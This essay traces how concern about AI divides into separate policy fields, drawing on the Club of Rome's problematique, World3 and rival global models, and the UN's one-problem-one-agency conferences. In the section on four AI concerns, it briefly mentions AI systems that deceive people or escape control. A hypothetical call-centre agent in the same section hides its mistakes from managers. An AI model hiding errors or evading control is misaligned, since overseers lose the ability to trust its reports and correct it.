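# How concern about AI divides into separate policy fields, and what that does to the governance of catastrophic risk

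## The world problematique and the idea of a policy silo

Concern about artificial intelligence (AI) includes fears that AI systems will escape human control, that they already treat people unfairly, that criminals and hostile states will use them in attacks, and that they will put people out of work. Governments, researchers and campaigners can treat these as one subject or as several. If they divide the subject, they also divide the money, the expertise and the duty to act. People faced a similar choice half a century ago over population, poverty, pollution and war. In 1970 the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and business leaders, argued that the world's problems formed one interacting system, the "problematique", and that nobody could solve them one at a time.

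### The Club of Rome and its proposal

The Club grew out of the shared concerns of Aurelio Peccei and Alexander King. Peccei was an Italian industrialist who had worked for Fiat and on development projects in Latin America. King was a British scientist who ran science policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body of the industrialised countries. King had read a 1965 speech in which Peccei warned that humanity was unprepared for the wider effects of a very fast scientific and technical revolution. In April 1968 Peccei brought 36 economists, scientists and officials to the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome to map the crises ahead. According to the Club of Rome's *A seed planted for the planet* (2026), the meeting broke up in technical disagreements and quarrels over words. A few participants kept talking at Peccei's home afterwards and named themselves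 the Club of Rome. In a separate history, the Club of Rome (2026) reports that the group did agree on a global perspective, a long view, and the recognition that economic, environmental, political and social problems are connected.

The founders were largely insiders, so the complaint about compartments came partly from people who worked in them. Schmelzer (2017), in *‘Born in the corridors of the OECD’*, argues that the Club came into being within the OECD and that debates there strongly influenced its early thinking.

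The Club set out its case in a research proposal, *The Predicament of Mankind* (1970), which asked for $900,000 and fifteen months to build a rough model of the world's problems and their interactions. Hasan Özbekhan, a Turkish American systems scientist, was to direct the work. He argued that when people call the troubling parts of a situation "problems", they expect each to have a "solution" that they can find by studying that problem on its own. Özbekhan granted that this works for much of engineering but thought it failed for poverty, endemic ill health, urban decay and crime. Endemic ill health, for instance, is hard to separate from poverty. A solution in one category may also produce a problem in another. He blamed the fall in death rates in developing countries for more poverty, unrest and overpopulation. He also thought specialists put their effort in the wrong place. Agronomists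 who strive for higher yields per acre, for example, may never ask whether farming is still the only feasible answer to hunger.

Özbekhan concluded that "the fragmentation of reality into closed and well-bounded problems" creates a new problem that lies beyond the concepts people ordinarily use. He called it the meta-problem, or problematique. The term covers how problems affect one another as well as the problems themselves. Five drawings in the proposal illustrate this with shaded shapes that first lie apart, then touch, overlap and merge into a tangle. In the final drawing, a model has brought out a core and the links around it.

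Özbekhan also made a stronger claim. He wrote that institutions quickly harden around whatever corrective action they take on a single problem, and that if such partial cures are insufficient or irrelevant, each one makes the whole worse and adds something irreversible to it. That conclusion does not follow, because a cure can leave a great deal undone and still do no damage elsewhere. He supported the claim with the death-rate example but no measurements, and birth rates later fell in most developing countries too, which weakens the example. He did call the premise a surmise, and the Club of Rome wanted the model partly to find out which interactions were dangerous. By 1973, the Club's note on its own progress, *The New Threshold*, said only that treating single issues separately "seems" to increase difficulties elsewhere.

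He also observed that almost all the large problems were global in scope, while existing political institutions coped badly with anything outside their strictly defined jurisdictions. This observation has held up better, and it does not depend on the idea that every partial cure backfires.

For working purposes Özbekhan broke the problematique down into 49 "Continuous Critical Problems", in no particular order and, he warned, far from complete. They include:

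- the growing output, destructive power and accessibility of weapons (number 3)
- the mechanisation and bureaucratisation of almost everything people do (7)
- inadequate and obsolete institutions (25)
- widespread unemployment and under-employment (31)
- a growing readiness to settle for a technological fix, whatever the problem (44)
- poor understanding of the problems themselves, of how they interact, and of what they and the current cures for them will lead to (49)

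Some entries, such as weapons and unemployment, are conditions in the world. Others, such as obsolete institutions, technological fixes and poor understanding, are faults in how people respond to those conditions, so the list includes the handling of problems as a problem in its own right. A labour ministry can take charge of unemployment (number 31), but it is hard to think of a ministry that would take charge of poor understanding (number 49).

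Jones (2022), in *Global Elephants in the Room*, objects that any list of the world's problems depends on who compiles it. The people who defined what counted as critical for the list of 49 were mostly Western experts, and people in the Global South might have put other things first. Özbekhan partly recognized this difficulty when he wrote that nothing is a problem except in relation to a value, and that the study must therefore state its values at the outset. But he then chose "ecological balance" and treated it as self-evidently good. The objection does not refute the interactions between problems, but it does mean that the full set is not a neutral baseline for judging its parts, because someone has to decide what belongs in it.

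Özbekhan never carried out the study. The Club's executive committee found that he had not produced a workable method and turned to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose computer model led to *The Limits to Growth* in 1972.

### Communities, silos and fragmentation

Özbekhan wrote about the division of reality into concepts. Political scientists have mostly studied the division of work among people and organisations, and their vocabulary is more exact than his.

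A policy community consists of the officials, experts, campaigners and funders who regularly work on one policy problem. The British scholars who brought the term into use in the late 1970s defined it more narrowly. Richardson, in *Government, Interest Groups and Policy Change* (2000), quotes two of their definitions. For R. A. W. Rhodes, a policy community has stable relationships, a highly restricted membership, and insulation from other networks and the general public. For Grant Jordan, it exists only where the members share a view of the problem. Richardson doubts that many real communities stay so closed. In Britain, the road lobby dominated the transport ministry for years, until the 1970s, when environmental and local groups that never entered the ministry's inner circle used public inquiries into new highways to persuade the public that road building was a problem rather than a solution.

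A policy silo is a policy community that has its own experts, money and institutions but little exchange with other communities whose problems affect its own. This is close to Rhodes's definition. The term is usually a criticism. *Breaking Out of Policy Silos*, published by the OECD, where the Club of Rome took shape, describes silos as harmful divisions that people take for granted. *Policy integration, policy coherence, and whole-of-government approaches*, a systematic review of advice to policymakers, records the counterargument that silos exist for good reasons, including expertise and clear accountability.

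Fragmentation is the division of one area of concern among several institutions or communities. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) use the term neutrally and treat fragmentation as a matter of degree. They point out that every area of world politics is fragmented to some extent. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia. Areas differ in how closely their institutions connect, whether the institutions' basic norms conflict, and whether the important actors support the same institutions.

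Fragmentation is synergistic when one core institution includes nearly all countries and the others fit closely around it. Ozone protection is the standard example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 govern the later amendments, each of which controlled new substances. Not every government had ratified every amendment, so the arrangement resembled concentric circles, but no significant institution worked on the issue outside it.

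Fragmentation is cooperative when the links are looser, or some important countries stay outside the core, but the parts avoid open conflict. Biermann and colleagues put the climate regime of 2009 in this category. Almost every state belonged to the United Nations climate convention of 1992, but the United States had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries. Emissions trading in the European Union and various partnerships operated alongside these treaties, mostly with some acknowledgement of the UN process.

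Conflictive fragmentation means that barely connected institutions pursue incompatible norms, with different coalitions behind them. Two treaties that cover plant genetic resources are an example. The Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their biological resources, while the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) is meant to strengthen and harmonise intellectual property rights. Developing countries opposed industrialised ones in negotiations over the two treaties, and governments then signed further agreements to reinforce one side or the other.

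The types can occur together, and a field can move from one to another. Fragmentation can also be deliberate. Biermann and colleagues note that the United States and its partners set up rival climate forums in response to the UN regime. Their scheme describes treaties and international organisations, so it needs some adapting for research communities, which do not ratify agreements, but its questions about links, norms and allies still apply.

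### Four concerns about AI

AI safety is the research and policy community concerned mainly with AI systems that fail, deceive people or escape human control, in the worst case catastrophically. Its members work at AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government testing bodies, often with money from a few large donors. They most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. They want technical methods that make systems do what people intend, and tests for dangerous abilities before release. Some also want to halt the development of more powerful systems.

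The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency and harm to people from AI already in use. Typical cases are a lending model that turns down applicants from one neighbourhood, or a face-recognition match that sends the police to the wrong address. The community includes computer scientists, sociologists, lawyers and civil rights organisations. They ask for independent audits, disclosure, a right to challenge automated decisions and bans on some uses.

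AI security mainly concerns defence and intelligence officials, cybersecurity firms and the security staff of AI companies. They fear attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and attacks that use AI, such as automated hacking. They also worry about how both affect national security. They favour stronger protection for models and data centres, export controls on advanced chips, and a lead over rival states.

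Concern about AI and labour covers jobs, wages, working conditions and workers' bargaining power. Trade unions, labour economists and labour ministries share this concern, though many of them work on employment in general and treat AI as one cause of change among others. They fear both mass redundancy and jobs in which software assigns tasks and rates workers. Most of their proposals come from older labour policy: consultation with workers before an employer introduces an AI system, collective agreements, limits on surveillance, retraining and income support.

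One person may hold several of these concerns, and one event may raise all four. For example, a company might replace its call-centre staff with an AI agent that serves callers with some accents worse than others, leaks customer records and hides its mistakes from managers. Three of the concerns have forerunners among the 49 problems of 1970, which include discrimination against minorities, weapons and unemployment. Loss of control has no real forerunner. The closest entry, mechanisation, is about the spread of machinery and bureaucracy and does not cover machines that resist correction.

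Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of major institutions or the permanent loss of human control. AI safety researchers talk about it most, but the definition is not limited to their field. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid, or a breakdown of institutions under mass unemployment, would also count if it were large enough.

A coverage gap is a risk that no institution has the duty, the powers or the expertise to handle. Some writers include gaps in their definition of fragmentation. *Examining the influence of health sector coordination*, a study of county health systems in Kenya, distinguishes duplication, where several bodies perform the same task, from fragmentation, where spreading related work across several bodies leads to gaps or misalignment. Biermann and colleagues prefer a neutral definition, under which a divided field may or may not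 have gaps.

Does concern about AI divide the way concern about the world's problems did? If it does, which catastrophic risks do the separate communities cover, which do they miss, and which does the division itself create?

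## How one world model became many specialised models

The Club of Rome had its list of 49 connected problems but no way to calculate how they affected one another. In June 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered a method he called system dynamics, which he had used to build computer models of factories and cities. Within three weeks he had a first model of the world. With $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, a team under his colleague Dennis Meadows developed it into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. Forrester's first version had about 40 equations and World3 about 200, according to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science.

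### Five variables and one region

World3 covered population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. System dynamics represents the world as stocks, which are amounts at a given moment, and flows, which add to the stocks or drain them. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) gives examples: births add to population and deaths reduce it, while investment adds to capital and wear reduces it. Non-renewable resources had only an outflow, because the modellers treated them as irreplaceable. A feedback loop arises when the size of a stock changes its own flows or those of another stock.

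An example with invented numbers shows how such loops turn growth into decline. An economy starts with 100 units of industrial capital. Each year its firms add new machinery equal to 7 percent of the stock, and 5 percent wears out, so capital grows at 2 percent. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the first chapter of *The Limits to Growth*, gives a rule of thumb that the doubling time is 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, which here is 35 years. Twice as much capital uses up minerals and fuel twice as fast. Miners turn to poorer deposits, extraction absorbs more of the economy's output, and firms have less to invest. If new machinery drops to 4 percent of the stock while wear stays at 5 percent, the 200 units of capital gain 8 a year and lose 10, so capital shrinks.

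Industry declined in roughly this way in World3's standard run, which continued historical trends. Population kept rising for some time afterwards because of delays in the system, then fell as food and medical services ran short. The team tried doubling the resource stock, unlimited nuclear power with recycling, strict pollution control, higher farm yields and perfect birth control. Singly or together, these changes still led to collapse by 2100, sometimes through pollution or hunger instead of resource scarcity. A stable world needed a package of measures starting in 1975, including an average of two children per family, a halt to growth in industrial capital per person, and a three-quarters cut in resource use and pollution per unit of output. The same package failed if it started in 2000.

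World3 put Özbekhan's central idea, that a remedy for one problem can worsen another, into equations, but it dropped most of his list. It left out weapons, governments and political conflict, and it lost the differences between countries by averaging the whole world into one region. Values appeared only as settings that the modellers could change, such as the number of children people wanted. The stable run depended on people wanting smaller families and on someone halting industrial growth, but nothing in World3 explained how either might happen. The largest cut in scope therefore came with the most integrated model, before anyone specialised. The narrower scope gave the Club assumptions explicit enough for opponents to change them and run the model again.

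### The argument over technology

The Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex was the first group to get the technical documentation for World3, and in 1973 it published a book-length critique, *Models of Doom*. The same year William Nordhaus, a young economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's earlier version of the model. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022), a history of how global modellers have treated technology, shows that the two critiques started from different disciplines but made much the same complaint. World3 had no prices and no substitution, whereas in a real economy, when copper becomes scarce, its price rises and firms recycle it, prospect for more or switch to aluminium. Marie Jahoda of SPRU wrote that the model needed "an extra variable – man". Both SPRU and Nordhaus found that small changes to the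 rate of technological progress altered the model's behaviour and could even remove the collapse.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a later paper. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, built a much simpler economy in which output depends on labour (with a weight of 0.6), capital (0.2), land (0.1) and natural resources (0.1). A weight of 0.1 means that 10 percent more land yields about 1 percent more output. Population grows by 1 percent a year, the amount of land is fixed, and resource use shrinks by 0.5 percent a year as deposits run down. Capital keeps pace with output. Without technological progress, living standards fall, just as in World3. To prevent this, progress must make up for two drags:

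- Land and resources, with a combined weight of 0.2, do not grow with the population: 0.2 × 1 percent = 0.2 percent a year.
- Resource use also shrinks: 0.1 × 0.5 percent = 0.05 percent a year.

Progress above 0.25 percent a year therefore turns decline into growth. The historical rate in developed countries was between 1 and 2 percent.

This shows that the collapse depended on an assumption about technology, but it does not show that growth is safe. The calculation works only if people can keep replacing scarce resources with labour and capital. If production needs some minimum of a resource, and no invention lowers that minimum, output must eventually decline whatever happens to prices. The calculation also leaves out pollution. Separately, Nordhaus supposed that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air would be catastrophic and that nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output. On those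 assumptions, world output could have risen only about a quarter above its level at the time. He stressed that nobody had shown the assumptions to be realistic, and concluded that the dispute was an empirical one about rates of progress and substitution. The economist Kenneth Simons used World3 itself to estimate how fast several key technologies would have to improve to prevent collapse, so that he could compare those rates with actual ones.

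The MIT team replied to Sussex that World3 did contain technology. Cassen and Cointe recount that the team had included technologies already in use and feasible ones not yet adopted. It had left out technologies that were not yet feasible, because it was uneasy about relying on ones "that have not yet been invented and whose side effects we cannot assess". This rule is sensible for planning, since such inventions may never come, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. *The Limits to Growth* called a sudden decline the "most probable result" of continuing present trends, and steady invention was one of those trends.

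Events since then have not settled the matter. Graham Turner and Gaya Herrington compared the standard run with later data and found a good fit, according to an article on the website Resilience. But industrial output in that run does not start falling until the mid-2020s, so these comparisons mostly cover years of growth, which a model without a collapse would also have predicted. The team's 1992 sequel made a riskier prediction, of an earlier decline. In its baseline scenario, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 percent over the next three decades, whereas actual food production per person has risen.

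### A model for each client

Critics also objected to treating the world as a single average, and the Club of Rome paid for a second model that divided it into regions. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel presented the World Integrated Model in 1974, with ten regions, 85 age groups and, by their own count, more than 100,000 equations. It could represent events that World3 could not, such as the United States restricting food exports to hold down prices at home. In that run, starvation in South Asia came sooner and spread further. Users chose political responses such as the export restriction from a set of scenarios. The regional detail required so many equations that few people could check them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ended up with a version of the model for military planning, and the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Mines were using one too.

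Other groups built models to answer their own questions. When the Club presented early results in Rio de Janeiro, its mostly Latin American audience objected that the crisis had already arrived for two-thirds of humanity. A team led by Amilcar Herrera at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina then asked whether every region could meet its people's basic needs. It later expanded its model for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The model divided labour and capital among food, housing, education and other sectors to maximise life expectancy. In the model, every region except Asia could meet basic needs within about 30 years if each shared its income equally. If incomes stayed as unequal as they were, developing countries would have needed their economies to grow by 10 to 12 percent a year, which the team considered impossible.

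The Bariloche team's model included inequality, which World3's global averages had hidden, but dropped World3's resource limits. The modellers reviewed the data on natural resources separately, concluded that resources would last, and made them unlimited at constant cost in the model, so it could not test World3's main claim. The model relied just as heavily on the assumption that technology would improve every year at no cost. In a run where technological progress stopped, the economies of Africa and Asia collapsed.

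The United Nations wanted to know whether physical limits would prevent it from meeting its development targets, and commissioned a model from the economist Wassily Leontief. His method, input-output analysis, tracks what each industry buys from every other, so that steel production cannot expand unless coal and ore production do too. The study, published in 1977, covered 15 regions and 45 economic sectors. It found no insurmountable physical barriers to development in the twentieth century, but at the UN's minimum growth targets, average incomes in rich countries stayed at twelve times those in poor ones. The model dropped most feedback, so economic growth did no harm to ecosystems and population followed UN projections. Some journalists reported that the study had discredited *The Limits to Growth*, although the modellers had warned that it could not settle that debate.

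The OECD set up the Interfutures project in 1976 under Jacques Lesourne, a French civil servant. The project studied how Western countries could adapt to their growing interdependence with the global South. It used a modified British government model and concluded that growth and free trade offered the best future.

These answers suited the organisations that received them. The ILO's World Employment Conference adopted basic needs as a development target, and the OECD already favoured open markets. This does not prove that the clients dictated the results, which could have come mostly from the choice of question and starting assumptions. Cassen and Cointe also find that all three teams borrowed the same standard tools from economics and represented technology by coefficients set in advance, so their models shared a weakness even though the teams disagreed about how to organise the world.

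Having several models did have a scientific use. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) compared seven global models, some of them built to refute others, and listed their shared findings. There was no known physical or technical reason why everyone's basic needs could not be met. Population and physical capital could not grow forever on a finite planet. Purely technical changes were not enough to bring about a desirable future in any of the models. A finding shared by rival models is better evidence than any single run, though the Bariloche team had assumed the point about basic needs from the start.

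### Separate models in one government

US federal agencies had long made their own projections of population, food and energy. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter asked for a one-year study of how the world's population, resources and environment would change by 2000. The resulting report, *Global 2000*, took three years. Its staff decided to use the agencies' existing data and models, so they had to find out whether these fitted together.

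They did not. *Major Global Modeling Studies* quotes the staff's finding that "each agency has its own idiosyncratic way of projecting the future". Officials had generally used the projections as if they were consistent, although nobody had designed the models to work together. The staff identified several conflicts:

- The economic projection had the real price of wheat falling by 0.6 percent a year and the price of oil holding steady in the early 1980s. The food and energy projections had the same prices rising by 2.1 and 5 percent a year over roughly the same period.
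- The population projection had birth rates in poor countries falling because of continued social and economic progress. The economic and food projections showed only marginal gains in income and food per person, with declines in some of those countries.
- No projection allowed for competing uses. The same water was available for both irrigation and energy development, and the same barrel of oil for transport, electricity and chemicals.

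Such errors can compound. If poor countries develop more slowly than the demographers expected, their birth rates stay higher, and the food projection assumes too few people. The staff adjusted some figures and used one agency's results as another's inputs where they could, but the projections still had almost no feedback between them. The staff concluded that the executive agencies could not give the president consistent projections of population, resources and the environment.

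Marion Clawson of the research institute Resources for the Future reviewed the report in Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*. He wrote that its 40-page part headed "Closing the Loops" was "virtually a total repudiation" of the agency projections just before it. He also pointed out that experts could disagree even within one subject. The Census Bureau's middle projection for world population in 2000 was 6.4 billion, while a University of Chicago centre using much the same method projected 5.9 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

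The staff believed that the missing connections, if anything, made the outlook too optimistic. This is plausible where two sectors counted on the same water or oil. But prices can have the opposite effect, because people use less of what becomes expensive. Updated projections soon lowered energy demand partly for that reason. Without a joint model, nobody could be sure whether the combined errors made the outlook too optimistic or too pessimistic.

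Legislators later proposed an interagency council to supply "internally consistent projections". *Global Foresight Bills*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned in its subtitle of "The Danger of Centralized Data Sources". That worry has some substance, because if every department uses the same oil price, their plans will agree, but an error in the price will make them all wrong. An office that compares the departments' assumptions and publishes the conflicts, as the *Global 2000* staff did, avoids some of that danger because it leaves the separate projections in place.

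### From energy to climate

Modellers disagreed about whether to narrow their questions. Meadows and colleagues open their book with an old story about a man who drops his key in the house but looks for it outdoors because the light is better there. They update the story by adding a specialist, who stands in the light and tries to move the lamp closer to the key, and a global modeller, who gropes in the dark where the key might be.

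The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria that brought together scientists from East and West, ran an energy programme from 1973 to 1981 under Wolfgang Häfele, involving 148 people. The programme's final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, kept the global scale and long horizon of the earlier models but concentrated on energy, including its effect on carbon dioxide and the climate. It set aside political and economic organisation to give governments what the institute called a factual basis for their decisions.

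Three linked computer models produced its scenarios to 2030. One estimated energy demand, one worked out supply, and one calculated the costs to the wider economy. Results were supposed to pass between the models until they agreed, but staff were still transferring them by hand when the report came out. Bill Keepin, who worked at IIASA, tested the models and found that they did little more than reproduce the assumptions fed into them. The large future role for fast-breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, depended on an unexplained drop in their cost around 2000. The energy analyst Amory Lovins complained that Häfele's group was optimistic about the costs of technologies it liked and pessimistic about the others. So the choice between nuclear power and small-scale renewables still depended on outlook, but fewer people would notice this because the outlook was now built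 into the cost figures.

Even critics of the scenarios praised a less publicised part of the same programme. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojša Nakićenović collected about 300 cases of one energy source or technology displacing another, from 30 countries between 1860 and 1975, and measured how fast the changes happened. Sussex and MIT had argued over how adaptable people are, and this work showed how quickly people had adapted in one field.

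In the 1990s, governments that had agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases wanted to know when to cut emissions and at what cost. They turned to integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Nordhaus built one of the first. These models were integrated in a narrower sense than the 1972 world model, because they joined the parts of one problem, climate change.

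The answer again depended on how modellers treated technology. In 1996 three American researchers, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds, argued for investing in research while putting off large emission cuts. In the models they drew on, a fixed coefficient reduced energy use per unit of output each year, whatever governments did. If progress arrives by itself, it makes sense to wait. The energy economist Michael Grubb objected that technologies become cheaper because people build and use them. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20 percent, for example, a device that costs $100 falls to $80 after one doubling and $64 after two, and waiting postpones the savings. By the mid-2000s most of these models included learning of this kind or the effects of research spending. This was scientific progress, because the fixed coefficient had fitted the historical record poorly and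 its replacements could be compared with data on real costs.

Cassen and Cointe find that as modellers became more skilled at representing technology, they argued less openly about their conflicting worldviews. Teams in the 1970s had said outright what kind of society they wanted, but by the 1990s they mostly discussed coefficients. Greater skill did not necessarily cause this change. Climate negotiators had already decided which question to ask, so modellers had less reason to debate the future of civilisation. The disagreement nevertheless persisted. Many recent climate scenarios depend on burning crops or wood for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, which nobody yet does at the necessary scale. Critics have revived the old MIT objection to plans that rely on technology people do not yet have, and some again call for less growth.

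Narrowing the models mostly improved their treatment of technology, because a smaller question let modellers replace guesses with measurements. But it lost the connections between subjects. The *Global 2000* staff could not have used better models of energy or population to check whether all the agencies' projections could be true at once. World3 had already left out weapons and failing institutions, so specialisation did not cause that gap. At the conference that led to *Groping in the Dark*, the global modellers agreed that social and political forces would shape the future most, and that their models represented those forces least well.

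## How each problem acquired its own agency, treaty and experts

While modellers were dividing the world into sectors, diplomats at the United Nations were holding a separate conference on each of its problems. They knew that the problems were connected. *Learning to Learn* (Haas and Haas, 1995), an article on how officials in international organisations come to see problems differently, cites a warning that the US National Academy of Sciences wrote before the UN's first environment conference. The Academy wrote that institutions could barely cope with the social problems they already had, and that environmental problems were adding a heavy and unfamiliar burden.

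The UN's founders in 1945 treated military security, stable currencies and public health as separate matters and set up separate bodies for them. Governments also agreed a separate treaty on narcotic drugs in 1961 and two more later, according to the United Nations' *Conferences that changed the world*. The conferences of the 1970s extended this practice to new problems.

### One conference for each problem

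The environment came first, with the UN conference in Stockholm in June 1972. Maurice Strong, the Canadian businessman who ran the preparations, organised the work on three levels. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) describes them as a report by leading experts on the state of the environment, a plan for future action, and a few issues on which governments could act at once. The action plan became a model for later UN conferences.

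*United Nations Water Conference in Retrospect* (1984) lists seven more "mega-conferences" that had followed by 1981. A timeline of UN meetings kept by Friends of Governance also lists conferences on women and on climate.

| Year | Problem | City | What the conference left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Environment | Stockholm | UN Environment Programme (UNEP) |
| 1974 | Population | Bucharest | An action plan, with an existing UN population fund to support it |
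| 1974 | Food | Rome | World Food Council; International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| 1975 | Women | Mexico City | An action plan and a small fund |
| 1976 | Human settlements | Vancouver | The UN agency now called UN-Habitat |
| 1977 | Water | Mar del Plata | An action plan, but no agency |
| 1977 | Desertification | Nairobi | An action plan, which UNEP coordinated |
| 1979 | Climate | Geneva | A research programme under the World Meteorological Organization |
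| 1979 | Science and technology for development | Vienna | An intergovernmental committee and a temporary fund |
| 1981 | New and renewable energy | Nairobi | An action plan, but no agency |

A conference was more likely to produce an agency if there was a definite job for it to do and someone would pay for it. Oil exporters and industrialised countries contributed about $1 billion in total to the agricultural fund, which lends to poor farmers. By the time it opened in 1977, Rome had four UN food organisations. Water had no UN agency of its own, and many agencies dealt with it as a sideline.

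Governments gave UNEP the job of persuading the rest of the UN to take the environment into account, but no authority over other agencies and little money to offer them. Haas and Haas judge that its coordinating board, which met from 1972 to 1977, and the group of officials that replaced it both failed for this reason.

### Arms control on its own track

Weapons were number 3 on Özbekhan's list, but governments kept them off the conference circuit for most of the decade. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated directly over their largest missiles. A committee in Geneva handled treaties involving more countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna inspected civilian nuclear plants. Ten days before the Stockholm conference opened, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow, which limited defences against missiles. The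 last principle of the Stockholm declaration urged states to agree on eliminating nuclear weapons "in the relevant international organs", meaning bodies other than the conference itself.

There was a reasonable argument for keeping the subjects apart. Haas and Haas object to the later fashion for combining military and ecological threats into one "international security" problem, because it suggests that nobody can protect ecosystems until war has ended, or keep the peace until development is sustainable. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missile defences in 1972 without settling anything about fisheries or soil. But the separation meant that hardly anyone was responsible for studying how a nuclear war would affect climate and harvests, and scientists did not study this seriously until the early 1980s.

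### The Brundtland report and the Rio conventions

In 1983 the UN set up the World Commission on Environment and Development under Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway. The commission was the most serious official attempt yet to reconnect the problems that the conferences had separated. Its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, popularised the term "sustainable development", meaning development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. The report argued that environment ministries spent their time repairing damage that other ministries caused, and that the ministries for finance, energy, farming and trade should answer for the environmental effects of their own policies. It also devoted a chapter to war and the arms race.

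Haas and Haas examined the responses of 13 international organisations, which together had $7.65 billion to spend in 1990 and 1991. The agencies had reason to act because the public expected them to look green and they feared losing responsibilities to one another. Haas and Haas conclude that only UNEP and the World Bank fully integrated the environment with their older work. The World Meteorological Organization, the World Health Organization and some units of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, partly did so. Most of the others added a few disconnected activities. Haas and Haas write that for many agencies, sustainable development was mainly an opportunity to "repackage their traditional activities".

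The result is even weaker than it looks, because governments had created UNEP to connect the environment with other issues, which leaves the World Bank as the only full conversion. But eight years is a short time to change a large organisation, and Stakeholder Forum's *WHAT Governance Programme*, written around 2002, is more favourable. It counts the spread of environmental programmes to the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and other agencies among the successes of modern environmental policy. The two assessments differ because Stakeholder Forum looked at whether agencies had such programmes, whereas Haas and Haas asked whether the programmes influenced the agencies' main work, which can easily continue unchanged after a programme is added.

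The commission's report led to the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, which more than 100 heads of state or government attended. They endorsed Agenda 21, an action plan for sustainable development that covered poverty, health, trade and the environment together. But binding commitments came in separate treaties. A General Assembly committee had negotiated the climate convention, and UNEP had hosted the talks on biodiversity. Both treaties opened for signature at Rio. African governments wanted a treaty on desertification, and the summit agreed to start negotiations, which ended in 1994. Governments could not agree on a forest treaty and settled for a statement of principles.

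Each of the three conventions has its own secretariat, conferences of member states and scientific advisers. All three may apply to the same woodland, because it stores carbon, shelters species and holds soil in place. Officials who wanted to promote all three aims would have to deal with three sets of meetings, often through different ministries.

Governments also created a Commission on Sustainable Development to follow up on Agenda 21. It could review and discuss, but it controlled neither the treaties nor the agencies' budgets, and the UN replaced it in 2013. *The Evolution of International Environmental Policy from 1972 to the Present* (2012) described the governance of the global environment as a "vexing issue" forty years after Stockholm. Brundtland's term "sustainable development" remained in use after the commission was replaced, and the UN used it again for its Sustainable Development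 Goals of 2015.

Haas and Haas offer one explanation. Experts broadly agreed on how pollution damages health and ecosystems, but much less on what sustainable development would cost industry or how it would affect a country's competitiveness. Governments also disagreed about values. Each subject the commission added alongside the environment brought in more people with reasons to object.

### Causes of the division

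Problems acquire their own institutions partly because nobody can attend to everything. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described the human nervous system as a serial processor, which works on one goal at a time and needs an interrupt mechanism for emergencies. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) apply his ideas to government in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. A president or a full legislature can debate only a few issues at a time. Governments manage thousands by leaving most of them to "subsystems", groups of specialists much like policy communities, which work in parallel and with little public attention.

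In US crime policy, for example, the federal government played a modest part until the late 1960s. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. When attention moved elsewhere, the specialists took over again, with more money and new programmes. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot tell which of the three trends came first, but they find that institutions created during a burst of attention often outlast it. Ministers at the UN conferences likewise attended to one problem at a time, and the bodies they set up carried on in parallel after the conferences ended.

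Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out in *The Politics of Attention* that subsystems often work with very incomplete models of their subject and filter out information that does not fit. For instance, the specialists who promoted pesticides to raise farm output once ignored the environmental effects. Limited attention explains why governments delegate, but not how they divide the work. They could, for example, have set up one agency for each major river basin to manage farming, water and settlements together.

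Experts often draw those lines. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, Peter Haas (1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised authority over some area of policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They gain influence when officials face a technical problem they do not understand and ask the experts for advice. The experts' interpretation shapes what the officials think their country's interests are. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can persist after the original uncertainty has gone.

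*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces nuclear arms control to American strategists who argued in the 1950s and 1960s that missile defences could make both sides less safe, since each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's shield. Their thinking spread through the US government and then to Soviet officials, and it formed the basis of the ABM Treaty. Adler also found that the strategists were several factions, united mainly by their opposition to the same rivals. Shared opponents can therefore hold an expert community together even when its members disagree on some things.

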